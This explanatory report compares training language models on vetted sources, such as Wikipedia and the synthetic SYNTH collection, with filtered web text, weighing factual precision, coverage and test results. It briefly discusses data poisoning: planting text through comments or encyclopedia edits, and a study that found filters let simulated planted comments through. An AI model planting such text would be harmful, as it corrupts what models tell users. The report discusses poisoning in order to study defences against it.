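# Training AI models on vetted sources or on the whole web: accuracy, coverage and resistance to poisoning

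## What would it mean to teach a model its basic facts from vetted sources?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its factual knowledge from its training text. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish and some people deliberately publish falsehoods. One proposed remedy is to teach models the core of subjects such as mathematics, history and established science mainly from vetted sources. A vetted source is one that identifiable people check before or soon after publication, such as a textbook, a peer-reviewed journal or a moderated encyclopedia. Those who prefer the web reply that web text, once software has cleaned it, teaches the same facts about as well and a great deal more.

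The proposal concerns foundational facts, which are settled, widely stated facts that much else depends on, such as a capital city, a date, a theorem or a physical law. One example is that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, though even this fact has conditions. The boiling point falls with air pressure, to about 95 °C in Denver, and at sea level it is closer to 99.97 °C on the temperature scale physicists now use.

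### Why a model learns what people wrote

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. These pieces are called tokens, and they average about three quarters of an English word. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training software then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

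Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its text, whether or not the text is true, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts that text. Suppose that of every 100 passages containing the words "at sea level, water boils at", 97 continue with 100 °C and 3 with 90 °C, and that nothing earlier in the passages tells the two groups apart. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.135 in natural logarithms, when the model assigns a probability of 97 percent to the right figure and 3 percent to the wrong one. A model that assigned 99.9 percent to the right figure would do worse, at about 0.208, because the three wrong passages would add so much to its loss. The damage here is slight, since software that always picks the most likely continuation will print 100 °C every time. The danger is greater for a fact that few people write about, because a handful of wrong passages can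 outnumber the right ones.

Vetting can remove the errors a model would copy, but not the ones it makes by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that large collections often contain many factual errors, which a model may repeat, but they also prove that pretraining on error-free text would still produce a model that states falsehoods. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. That bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and developers can later train it to admit that it does not know. Large models seldom err on facts that writers mention constantly, such as Einstein's birthday, but a small collection that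 mentions many facts only once could leave more room for guesses.

### How a web page becomes training text

Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007, might save a school's page explaining why water boils at 100 °C at sea level, along with billions of others. Companies often keep secret how they turn such pages into training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, published its procedure with counts in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Software extracted the main text from each page, then removed pages that came from blocklisted spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repeated phrases, or were not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.

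Next the software removed duplicates, which arise because crawlers revisit pages and other sites reprint them. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the pool. Near-copies made up 23 percent of what remained, and the software kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster, whether or not it was correct. If another site had reprinted the school's page with 90 °C in place of 100 °C, and the crawler had reached the reprint later, the software would have kept the reprint and removed the original. Finally, it removed repeated boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

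The software then sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality. The scorer was a simple classifier that had learned to tell ordinary web pages apart from chatbot conversations and posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Pages that resembled the conversations and forum posts scored high, and the institute repeated them more often in the final mix. It set the share of each topic by training many small models on different mixes and seeing which did best on test questions. The finished set came to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76 percent of them from web pages. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent. No person or program checked basic facts, such as the boiling point of water, at any stage.

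Other pipelines select for other qualities. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of their web collection, by scoring pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, score each page on nine qualities, including coherence, completeness and reasoning but not factual accuracy. They also found that a common rule for removing pages with too few letters also removes good scientific pages full of formulas. That rule could remove a derivation of the boiling point from vapour-pressure equations but keep a fluent page that gives the wrong number.

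Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how writing style affects the educational scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and roughly 6 or 7 percent of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it. Part of the rise could be deserved, since a tidier page may well teach better, but the rewriting was not meant to make any page more accurate.

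Some newer filters do include accuracy. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) judged in *CORTEX* that two older pipelines, C4 and DCLM, do not address factual accuracy and that FineWeb captures it only in part, though their comparison naturally favours their own system. Their quality score includes accuracy, and *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a filter that rates educational pages for accuracy separately from structure and engagement. Both systems get their scores from a language model, or from a smaller model trained to imitate one, so their accuracy scores can be no better than what the scoring model learned from its own training text.

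### Three aims that come apart

People who argue for vetted sources often want several things at once, and a collection can deliver one without the others.

The broadest aim is to reduce errors of any kind. A common measure is factual precision, the share of a model's checkable statements that a reference source supports. If a model makes 40 checkable statements about water and the reference supports 36, its precision is 90 percent. A model that makes only ten statements, all supported, scores 100 percent, so precision is of little use without a measure of coverage, which is the range of facts, languages, periods and viewpoints the model has learned something about.

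A narrower aim of using vetted sources is to reduce planted errors. Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change what a model says or does, for instance through comments on other people's websites or edits to an online encyclopedia. Filters offer limited help. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planted comments and found no significant difference between how often these and ordinary comments passed the filters. Resistance to poisoning is also separate from accuracy. Nobody can now poison a printed encyclopedia from 1911, but its science is badly out of date, while a live online encyclopedia may be right about nearly everything and still contain a malicious edit when a crawler copies it.

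Another consideration is traceability, which means that when a model gets a fact wrong, its developers can find the text it learned the error from and correct it. This depends on good records and does not strictly require vetting. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run built for outsiders to audit, but about 80 percent of its roughly 450 billion tokens came from the web, and its developers relied on the quality checks of earlier datasets without repeating them. An auditor might well find the page behind one of that model's errors, but nobody would have checked the page's facts.

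### Four ways to teach the boiling point of water

The strictest design uses only vetted text. The model would learn a substance's boiling point from chemistry textbooks, reference tables and encyclopedia articles, which usually state the pressure. The fact would appear in a narrow range of sentences. Vetted collections are also small by pretraining standards, so developers would have to train the model on the same passages many times.

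Developers can avoid that repetition with synthetic text, which is training text written by a model. They choose vetted passages containing the facts they want to teach and have a language model write many new texts from each. Researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities did this in *It's All Training* (2026). They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, and produced almost 80 billion tokens, largely questions and answers with reasoning steps. From a paragraph on boiling, their method would generate about a hundred questions that vary in difficulty, language, style and intended reader, each with an answer based on the paragraph. A fifth of the questions require a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so a question with the false premise that water boils at 50 °C at sea level could teach the model to object. The resulting models had high factual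 precision but lagged well behind on tests that reward broad web knowledge. The method also still relies indirectly on the web, because the questions were written by an adapted version of Google's Gemma 3, which was pretrained on a broad mix that included web text, and its mistakes could enter the new material.

A third option is to train on web text but give vetted sources extra weight, so that they appear more often than their natural share. The training text would then include the boiling point from pages all over the web, with the textbook version repeated several times. Developers have long mixed sources in roughly this way. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that curated sources supplied 18 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 16 percent for the Falcon models. However, "curated" is a looser word than "vetted",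 because it covers any collection assembled from chosen sources instead of a general crawl. By the same count, Google's PaLM was trained on 72 percent curated text, most of it online conversation. Extra weight also does not always go to the most carefully checked text. The Olmo 3 mix repeats mathematical web pages about four and a half times over, but uses only about two thirds of the available Wikipedia and Wikibooks text.

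The last design relies on filters alone. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) built a leading example, a set of 3.8 trillion tokens drawn entirely from Common Crawl. Its filter kept the tenth of pages that most resembled chatbot instructions and the same Reddit explanations. A model trained this way would learn the boiling point from homework sites, cooking blogs, forum arguments and reprinted encyclopedia entries. Cooks in the mountains would add the 95 °C figure and the reason for it. A page claiming 90 °C at sea level would stay in if it were well written, and the only safeguard would be the many pages that give the right number.

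### The two arguments

The case for vetted sources rests on five premises, each open to test.

1. A model repeats what its training text states, so text with fewer falsehoods produces a model with fewer falsehoods. Training a model on an encyclopedia alone is the most direct test.
2. Attackers can cheaply plant enough text on the open web to change a model. This depends on how poison gets into training data and how much of it an attacker needs.
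3. Vetted collections are much harder to poison. Some of them accept edits from strangers, so the size of the protection is a matter for measurement.
4. On foundational facts, vetted sources are right more often than filtered web text. The hard cases are those in which the trusted sources were themselves wrong.
5. People can agree on which sources to trust, at least for foundational facts. That turns on who does the choosing, and how.

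Developers should therefore teach foundational facts mainly from vetted sources.

The case for the web needs four.

1. A capable model needs more text, and more varied text, than vetted sources contain. The test is how much scale and coverage developers lose when they leave the web out.
2. Filtered web text trains a model at least as well as curated collections do. It has often won such comparisons, and what matters is why it won and whether the tests measured accuracy on basic facts.
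3. True statements of a well-known fact so outnumber false ones that neither mistakes nor poison can shift the model. This holds only if well-known facts really are harder to corrupt than obscure ones.
4. A model can read the whole web and still learn which sources to believe, perhaps with the help of source tags, which are labels such as a web domain attached to each training text. Experiments with such labels can test this.

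Developers should therefore train on filtered web text, and need not remove every false page from it.

Most of these premises could be true together. The sharpest conflict is over well-known facts, such as the boiling point of water. If poisoning cannot change what a model learns about them, then vetting adds no protection there, and the case for vetted sources has to rest on ordinary mistakes and on less famous facts. Elsewhere the two sides disagree mainly about how much coverage to give up for accuracy. Vetted text might be both more accurate and harder to poison, and still reduce a model's coverage by more than the accuracy is worth. Whether developers should teach basic facts mainly from vetted sources depends on that tradeoff as well as on the nine premises.

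## What happens when a model is trained on an encyclopedia alone?

The most direct way to test whether cleaner text makes a model more accurate is to train one on an encyclopedia and little else. Several groups have tried this with Wikipedia. On topics covered in its training data, a small model trained this way can match or beat web-trained models of the same size after far less training. It does much worse on other topics. Much of the gain also seems to come from how researchers rewrote the articles, so these experiments are weaker evidence for the value of vetting than they first appear.

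### Plain Wikipedia

For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models only on the text of English Wikipedia. The models had up to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens up to six times over. By the team's count, this was less than 5 percent of the text used to train competing models of similar size.

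The team tested the models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. The Wikipedia models answered 7.4 percent correctly. Two older web-trained models, Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B, scored 8.7 and 10.4 percent, and two newer ones scored 13.9 and 14.9 percent. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia, the Wikipedia models scored 66 percent, about level with the older models and seven or eight points behind the newer ones.

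Most of the gap with the newer models came from rare facts. Wikipedia probably contained those facts, since PopQA tests knowledge found there. But a model seldom learns a fact from one or two mentions, and the web repeats many facts that Wikipedia states only once.

### Why researchers rewrite the articles

Developers could try to make up for the missing repetition by showing the model the articles many more times, but this works poorly. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared this repetition with several kinds of rewriting. They took 3,449 questions with Wikipedia as a reference from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the relevant articles in different ways.

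Llama answered 7 percent of the questions before this training. The score rose to 16 percent with repeated articles, 26 percent with paraphrases, and 48 percent with questions and answers made from the articles. The team's own method, Active Reading, reached 66 percent, matching the original Llama's score when it was given the article. In Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study a particular article, such as placing events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones. It then carries out each proposal, and the results become new training text.

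The articles were the same each time, so vetting cannot explain the jump from 16 to 66 percent. Active Reading also did not include more of the answers than the other kinds of rewriting did. Lin and colleagues think it worked better because its texts were more varied.

Microsoft's Phi models had made training on model-written text popular. Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, matched the test scores of much larger models after training mostly on synthetic textbooks. A language model had written those textbooks, so they were not vetted sources. Lin and colleagues add that Phi's developers were not trying to teach facts, and that the models are poor at recalling them. Later Phi models again included selected web text.

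### How 58,698 articles became 80 billion tokens

The closest test of the proposal is SYNTH, the collection that PleIAs and its university partners describe in *It's All Training*. They began with the "vital articles", a list of topics that Wikipedia's editors think every encyclopedia should cover. The list has five levels, which widen from 10 articles to 50,000, according to the company's release post, *SYNTH* (2025). PleIAs used all 50,000 and added 8,698 specialised articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in early tests. It also included 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mainly about cooking, and 130 documents on recent events, AI research and the models themselves.

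Software split the 10,000 most important articles into sections and kept every section. It kept only the opening summary of each of the other 40,000 vital articles. These passages, the seed text, total about 80 million tokens.

A question-writing model then generated about a hundred questions from each passage. PleIAs had found that a large model given ordinary prompts kept producing the same few kinds of question, so it randomly chose settings for each question, such as difficulty and language. For a passage on the Roman general Scipio Africanus, the result might be a casual reader's simple question in French or an expert's request to compare Scipio with Hannibal.

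Another setting generates the one question in five that calls for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Half of these are negative, a quarter are ambiguous and a quarter are absurd, such as what Scipio said on the telephone. Without these questions, the model would learn to always answer confidently.

A second model wrote the answers using the original passage and the most similar other passage in the collection. It also wrote out the reasoning that leads to each answer, with symbols marking which steps are certain and which are doubtful. The training examples in SYNTH usually include the question, reasoning and answer but not the passage, so a model trained on them has to learn the fact. PleIAs also added exercises in arithmetic, multiple choice, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied documents.

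The finished collection holds about 78 million texts averaging roughly 1,000 tokens each. Because the texts are that long, a hundred questions per passage increased the number of tokens a thousandfold. Any mistake or malicious edit in a seed passage could spread into about a hundred texts.

### One design, three collections

To test whether the text made the difference, PleIAs trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps. It trained one on about two passes through SYNTH, another on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and the third on slightly more than one pass through FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDFs from the web. The Wikipedia and FinePDFs-Edu models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so PleIAs trained both further on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions.

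The SYNTH model averaged 42.2 percent on 22 multiple-choice tests and 24.3 percent on eight tests with open-ended questions. The plain Wikipedia model scored 26.1 and 10.2 percent, and the PDF model scored 25.1 and 13.5 percent. Random guessing gives about 25 percent on the multiple-choice tests, so the two comparison models' scores on them are almost no help in judging which of the two had learned more.

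*It's All Training* presents this as a win for SYNTH over filtered web data. It is just as much a win over plain Wikipedia, which is equally vetted and was all in the comparison model's training data. SYNTH's advantage must therefore come largely from something other than vetting. The rewriting may have made facts easier to learn, the question format may have given the model useful practice, or the models that wrote the text may have added knowledge of their own. The written-out reasoning explains only a little of the advantage. When PleIAs removed the reasoning and retrained the model, its open-ended score fell by 2.3 points and its factual recall hardly changed.

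A cleaner test, which PleIAs did not run, would apply the same rewriting to ordinary web pages and train a fourth identical model on the result. The three models also used equal computing power only if the computing power used to write SYNTH is left out. With its share of that included, the SYNTH model took about 2,400 hours of processor time, against roughly 950 for the Wikipedia model and 1,000 for the PDF model.

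### Accuracy on the topics the models studied

PleIAs measured factual precision by asking models about 500 topics drawn from SYNTH's seed articles. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each answer into individual claims and compared them with the topic's Wikipedia article. It marked each claim as supported or contradicted by the article, or as inconclusive if the article didn't contain enough information to decide.

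The team reports two scores. Precision is the number of facts the article supports divided by the number it either supports or contradicts. The macro score divides supported facts by all facts for each topic, including inconclusive ones, then averages across topics. Suppose a model states 20 facts about Scipio Africanus, and the article supports 8, contradicts 2 and leaves 10 unsettled. Precision is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, while the macro score for that topic is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Adding facts that the article doesn't settle therefore lowers the macro score without changing precision.

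| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Supported | Contradicted | Precision | Macro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad (SYNTH) | 56 million | 180 billion | 16.3% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 4 trillion | 26.0% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Baguettotron-350M (SYNTH) | 321 million | 200 billion | 32.4% | 17.3% | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 65.7% | 31.6% |
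| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 27.3% | 8.0% | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| Baguettotron-600M (SYNTH) | 594 million | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| OLMoE | 7 billion (1 billion active) | 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 16 billion (2.8 billion active) | 2 trillion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 82.9% | 38.3% |
| Baguettotron-MoE (SYNTH) | 13 billion (1 billion active) | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 81.7% | 46.3% |

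The last three models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token.

The 600-million-parameter model had a precision of 79.3 percent, against 65.7 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on about 230 times as many tokens. It also scored slightly higher than Phi-4-mini, a model six times its size. But the test favored SYNTH, because every topic came from the articles behind its training text. Qwen was trained on a far wider range of material.

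The advantage in precision disappears among the largest models. In the table in *It's All Training*, Baguettotron-MoE is slightly behind OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE on precision, by less than the margin of error, although the paper states that the SYNTH models lead on both scores in every size group. A larger share of Baguettotron-MoE's statements were also contradicted. It led on the macro score because fewer of its statements were impossible to check.

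Clean text alone was not enough to make the smallest model, Monad, accurate. It was trained on the same kind of SYNTH data as the others, yet Wikipedia contradicted its statements more often than it supported them. With only 56 million parameters, Monad could not store enough of its training data.

The SYNTH model's training data and the test's answers also both came from Wikipedia. If an article contains an error, a SYNTH model that repeats it is marked right, and a web-trained model that gives the correct fact is marked wrong. The scores therefore measure agreement with Wikipedia rather than accuracy, though the two are close on most of these topics. PleIAs also left its own models trained on plain Wikipedia and on PDFs out of this test. They would have made the fairest comparison because they shared the SYNTH model's design.

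### Topics outside the collection

PleIAs then asked Baguettotron-MoE about 600 topics that were not among the seeds. PleIAs chose them from Wikipedia's Good Articles, which editors have reviewed for quality, and matched them to the original topics in readership and in the share that were people. The model abstained on 67 percent of the new topics, up from 20 percent of the original ones, and its precision when it did answer fell from 82 percent to 62 percent. OLMoE, the web-trained model with about the same number of active parameters, abstained on only 7 percent of the new topics and kept a precision of 81 percent.

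SYNTH's text mentioned some of the new topics. On the 302 topics whose titles never appeared there, Baguettotron-MoE abstained 74 percent of the time, and its precision when it answered was 55 percent.

OLMoE's attempted answers on the 600 new topics contained 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones. Baguettotron-MoE's contained 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones. The web-trained model therefore produced about four times as many contradicted claims, but eleven times as many supported ones.

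Abstaining is useful, but it is not clear that training on vetted text causes it. PleIAs taught it deliberately, through the questions that call for something other than a confident answer. Developers could also train a web-trained model on similar questions, but *It's All Training* does not compare a SYNTH-trained model with one trained that way. Baguettotron-MoE's lower precision when it did answer is consistent with the proof by Kalai and colleagues that even a model trained on error-free text has to guess about facts it has not learned.

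Developers can add more seeds to cover a missing subject. PleIAs did this for telecommunications, using about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and 90 million tokens of technical standards. It rewrote these into about 460 million tokens and further trained its 600-million-parameter model on them. The model's score on a public telecommunications test rose from 41.6 to 56.7 percent. When it answered questions about the standards, the documents supported 38.8 percent of its factual claims, up from 21.5 percent, so most still lacked support.

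Even the whole of Wikipedia would leave gaps in a model's knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, looked up the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, in a copy of English Wikipedia. They found the relevant article for 776 questions, but could confirm that the article contained the answer for only 555. A model that had memorised every relevant article perfectly might therefore miss more than 40 percent of the questions, although the questions are deliberately obscure and some of the other answers may appear elsewhere in Wikipedia.

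### What rewriting loses and adds

Rewriting also weakens the vetting, since people checked the original article but nobody checks most of the new text. It also loses some facts. Wang and colleagues at Tencent applied two common rewriting methods to Wikipedia and had a language model check which facts remained. The methods kept 73 and 77 percent of them. They tended to drop minor people and places and individual table rows, and to shorten exact dates to a year. In articles with 100 or more facts, they kept only 61 and 67 percent.

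The Tencent team's own method first lists the facts in an article and then writes new text about each one, which raised the figure to 85 percent. But in a check of 500 articles, about 6 percent of the listed facts were wrong or had no clear support in the article.

Other facts change when a model rewrites the source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that when a model with 1 billion parameters turned ordinary documents into questions and answers, only 34.8 percent of the results had a relevant question and an answer that the document supported. Rewarding the model for staying faithful to the source raised the figure to 96.1 percent. Developers can therefore largely fix the problem, but in a collection the size of SYNTH, an error rate of 4 percent would still mean about 3 million faulty texts. PleIAs used larger models and gave them the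 source passage, which should help, but it does not report how often the answers matched the passage.

The results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the French health company Doctolib on 100,000 medical web pages. Doctolib gave five models the same instructions for rewriting the pages, trained a small medical model on each rewritten set, and compared the results on French medical tests. Three of the rewritten sets gave better results than the original pages, and two gave worse. One of the two worse sets came from MedGemma, which Google built specifically for medicine.

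A model writing without a source passage can draw only on what it learned in training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes text that a model generated from patterns linking one document to another, with no filter for factual errors. A second model found errors in 15 percent of the documents in a smaller collection and 9 percent in a larger one, both higher rates than it found in real text.

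SYNTH's passages constrain the models that write its text much more tightly, but those models were still trained on the web. PleIAs adapted Gemma 3 and made more than 80,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, to prepare these specialised models. SYNTH therefore shows that a model can learn a good deal from a small set of vetted articles once web-trained models have turned them into training material. Nobody has shown that those articles could produce a comparable model without that help.

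It is also unclear how far the results extend to large models. SYNTH's biggest model uses about 1 billion parameters at a time, and the collection contains no code. In its release post, *SYNTH*, PleIAs concedes that fully synthetic training will not yet let people build a GPT-5 equivalent at home.

### Adding an encyclopedia to a web-trained model

Lin and colleagues at Meta added rewritten Wikipedia articles to the training of Llama 3.1 8B, a model that had already learned from the web. They used a method called Active Reading to turn 6 million articles into 1 trillion tokens, mixed these with 1 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, and trained the model on the mixture four times over. The new model, WikiExpert-8B, correctly answered 23.5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, up from 7.3 percent before the added training. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters,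 scored 17.1 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 24.9 percent.

The gains on less obscure questions were smaller. WikiExpert's scores rose from 29.0 to 31.2 percent on Natural Questions and from 64.3 to 68.5 percent on TriviaQA, and the largest Llama stayed well ahead on both. Some of the improvement may come from the amount of extra training. The team compared WikiExpert with the original Llama and with larger models, but not with a Llama trained for the same 8 trillion tokens on ordinary text.

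The ordinary half of the mixture helped the model learn the encyclopedia. In earlier trials, Lin and colleagues had trained Llama on the articles behind their test questions, then added up to 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles. Recall of the original articles dropped sharply. It recovered when they made larger adjustments at each training step and mixed in more ordinary pretraining text, without spending more time on the test articles. The researchers do not know why this works. It is evidence against the strictest version of the proposal, since general text helped a model learn vetted text in this case.

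A small amount of rewritten Wikipedia can also help. Wang and colleagues replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a late stage of Olmo 3's training with their rewritten articles. The model's score on PopQA rose from 23.2 to 26.1 percent. Its average on 12 general tests rose by about one point, although it did worse on five of them.

The most telling result on foundational facts comes from another of the Tencent team's experiments, which took a web-trained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on 20 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia. The team grouped PopQA questions by the subject's monthly page views. Accuracy rose from 25 to 38 percent for subjects with fewer than 100 views, but went from 50.6 to 49.9 percent for those with more than 10,000, even though the model still missed half of those questions and had plenty of room to improve. Two other ways of rewriting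 Wikipedia did about as well. A larger model with 32 billion parameters gained only one to three points on the popular subjects. Extra training on a vetted source helped most with subjects that few people look up, whereas the proposal is mainly about facts that nearly everyone uses.

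## Why has filtered web text often beaten curated collections?

The strongest evidence against training models mainly on vetted sources comes from experiments in which researchers trained identical models on different collections and compared their test scores. Models trained on web text usually scored higher, provided software had cleaned the text first. Careful cleaning accounts for much of the advantage, and some of the best filters select pages that resemble the tests. Few of the tests measure how often a model states falsehoods, so the results are strong evidence that filtered web text produces more capable models, but only weak evidence that it produces more accurate ones.

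### RefinedWeb against The Pile

In the early 2020s many developers believed that a model trained on web text alone would be worse than one trained on hand-picked sources such as books and technical papers. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) challenged this belief in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They built RefinedWeb, about 5 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, and left out Wikipedia, the research-paper archive arXiv and other sites that curated collections draw on. Their software cleaned the pages much as Olmo 3's later did, and discarded almost 90 percent of the original documents. They used simple rules rather than a trained quality scorer, which they feared would add new biases.

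The main comparison was with The Pile, then the most popular public curated collection. It held about 340 billion tokens, only 18 percent of them from web crawls. The rest included books, technical articles and social media conversations, so much of the collection was not vetted.

The team trained models of the same design on each collection and averaged their scores on six tests. In these tests, the model has to choose a sensible ending for a passage, work out what a pronoun refers to, or answer multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score about 38 percent.

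| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4, an older filtered web collection | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb before removal of duplicates | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |

Models trained on barely cleaned web pages did slightly worse than models trained on The Pile, and those trained on filtered pages did slightly better. Removing duplicates from the filtered pages added almost two more points. Collection size cannot explain the result, because the models were the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, far fewer than either collection contains.

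The researchers also ran The Pile through their own cleaning software, with the rules adjusted to avoid discarding books and code. This removed two thirds of the text and raised the smaller model's score from 53.4 to 55.2 percent. The gap with RefinedWeb shrank from 2.8 points to 1.0, so most of The Pile's disadvantage came from duplicates and clutter rather than its choice of sources. Penedo and colleagues suspect that flaws in the original text extraction explain some of the remaining differences between collections.

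Web text kept its lead in longer training runs. After training on 350 billion tokens, the RefinedWeb models matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models at equal compute and clearly beat a comparison model that the team trained on The Pile.

### Adding Wikipedia and books to good web text

A curated collection that does worse than filtered web text on its own could still be a useful supplement to it. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a third of each of four web collections, including their own, DCLM-Baseline, with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code from GitHub and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting collections.

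The table keeps the original column names. "RPJ extras" are the added sources, taken from a public collection called RedPajama. Core is the average over 22 tests, and Extended is the average over all 53. Both use a scale on which 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. For example, a model that gets 55 percent on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25 percent, has a score of (55 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.4, or 40 on this scale.

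| Web text | Core: Base | Core: w/ RPJ extras | Extended: Base | Extended: w/ RPJ extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| RPJ CC only (RedPajama's web pages) | 24.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | 16.0 | 15.0 |

The extra sources helped the three weaker web collections and hurt the best one, DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues suspected this was because they had filtered DCLM-Baseline strictly but had not filtered the extra sources. They therefore applied the same filter to those sources and added the highest-rated parts of each one separately. The Core score still fell, from 31.7 with the web text alone to 31.5 with arXiv, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub.

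These drops are small, and the researchers say they could not adequately measure how much scores vary between training runs. The difference for arXiv could easily be due to chance. Code lowered scores the most, which is not surprising on tests that mostly concern language, and it may also explain part of the loss in the main experiment. The same models scored between 24.4 and 26.5 percent on MMLU, a four-choice exam in subjects from anatomy to physics. Guessing would give about the same result, so these scores cannot show whether Wikipedia had taught the models any more facts.

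### Why beginners' explanations beat encyclopedia style

Much of DCLM-Baseline's lead came from its filter, which looks for pages resembling chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations in simple terms. Li and colleagues also trained the same filtering software on other examples of good text, then compared language models, this time with 7 billion parameters, trained on the pages each version selected. The filter trained on instructions and Reddit posts led to a Core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia articles and 37.5 for a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

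All the training text in this comparison came from the web, so it tested a style of writing rather than the value of vetting. The pages the Wikipedia filter picked may not have been very typical of Wikipedia either. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that this kind of filter favours the features of its good examples that are least like ordinary web pages.

Still, beginners' explanations might teach a model more because they put the same fact in many different ways. An encyclopedia might state once that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, while on forums many people explain in their own words why pasta takes longer to cook in Denver. Variety of this kind seems to matter a great deal, judging by how much models gained from rewritten Wikipedia articles. The web already contains such restatements, so nobody has to generate them. DCLM-Baseline is especially repetitive.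 A single search for near-copies across the whole collection would have removed 85 percent of its documents, although the near-copies did not seem to harm the models.

None of the comparisons between web and curated text isolates this cause. Isolating it would take two web collections containing the same facts, one with many phrasings of each fact and the other with few.

Two further results from DataComp-LM cast doubt on choosing text by its reputation. Li and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when more sites, and more important ones, link to it. They then trained a model on each fifth of the ranking. The model trained on the top fifth had the lowest Core score, 26.1, compared with 27.8 for one trained on a random sample of all pages. They also asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge whether about 500 pages would be useful for training. The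 filter that agreed best with these judgements produced a model scoring about 28.5, while several filters that agreed less produced models scoring above 31.

The researchers suggest that people may choose text that is too uniform. Together, the two results suggest that people are poor judges of which text will raise a model's test scores. Neither shows that checked facts make worse training material, because the students and professors were judging usefulness rather than accuracy, and links measure popularity as well as reliability.

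### Choosing text that resembles the test

Pages full of questions and explanations may also lead to higher scores because they resemble the tests. Researchers at Apple deliberately selected for this resemblance in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They took practice questions from ten standard tests, ranked web pages by similarity to those questions, and trained models on the top tenth. These models needed less than half as much computing power to match the scores of models trained on DCLM-Baseline, and did better on nine of the ten tests.

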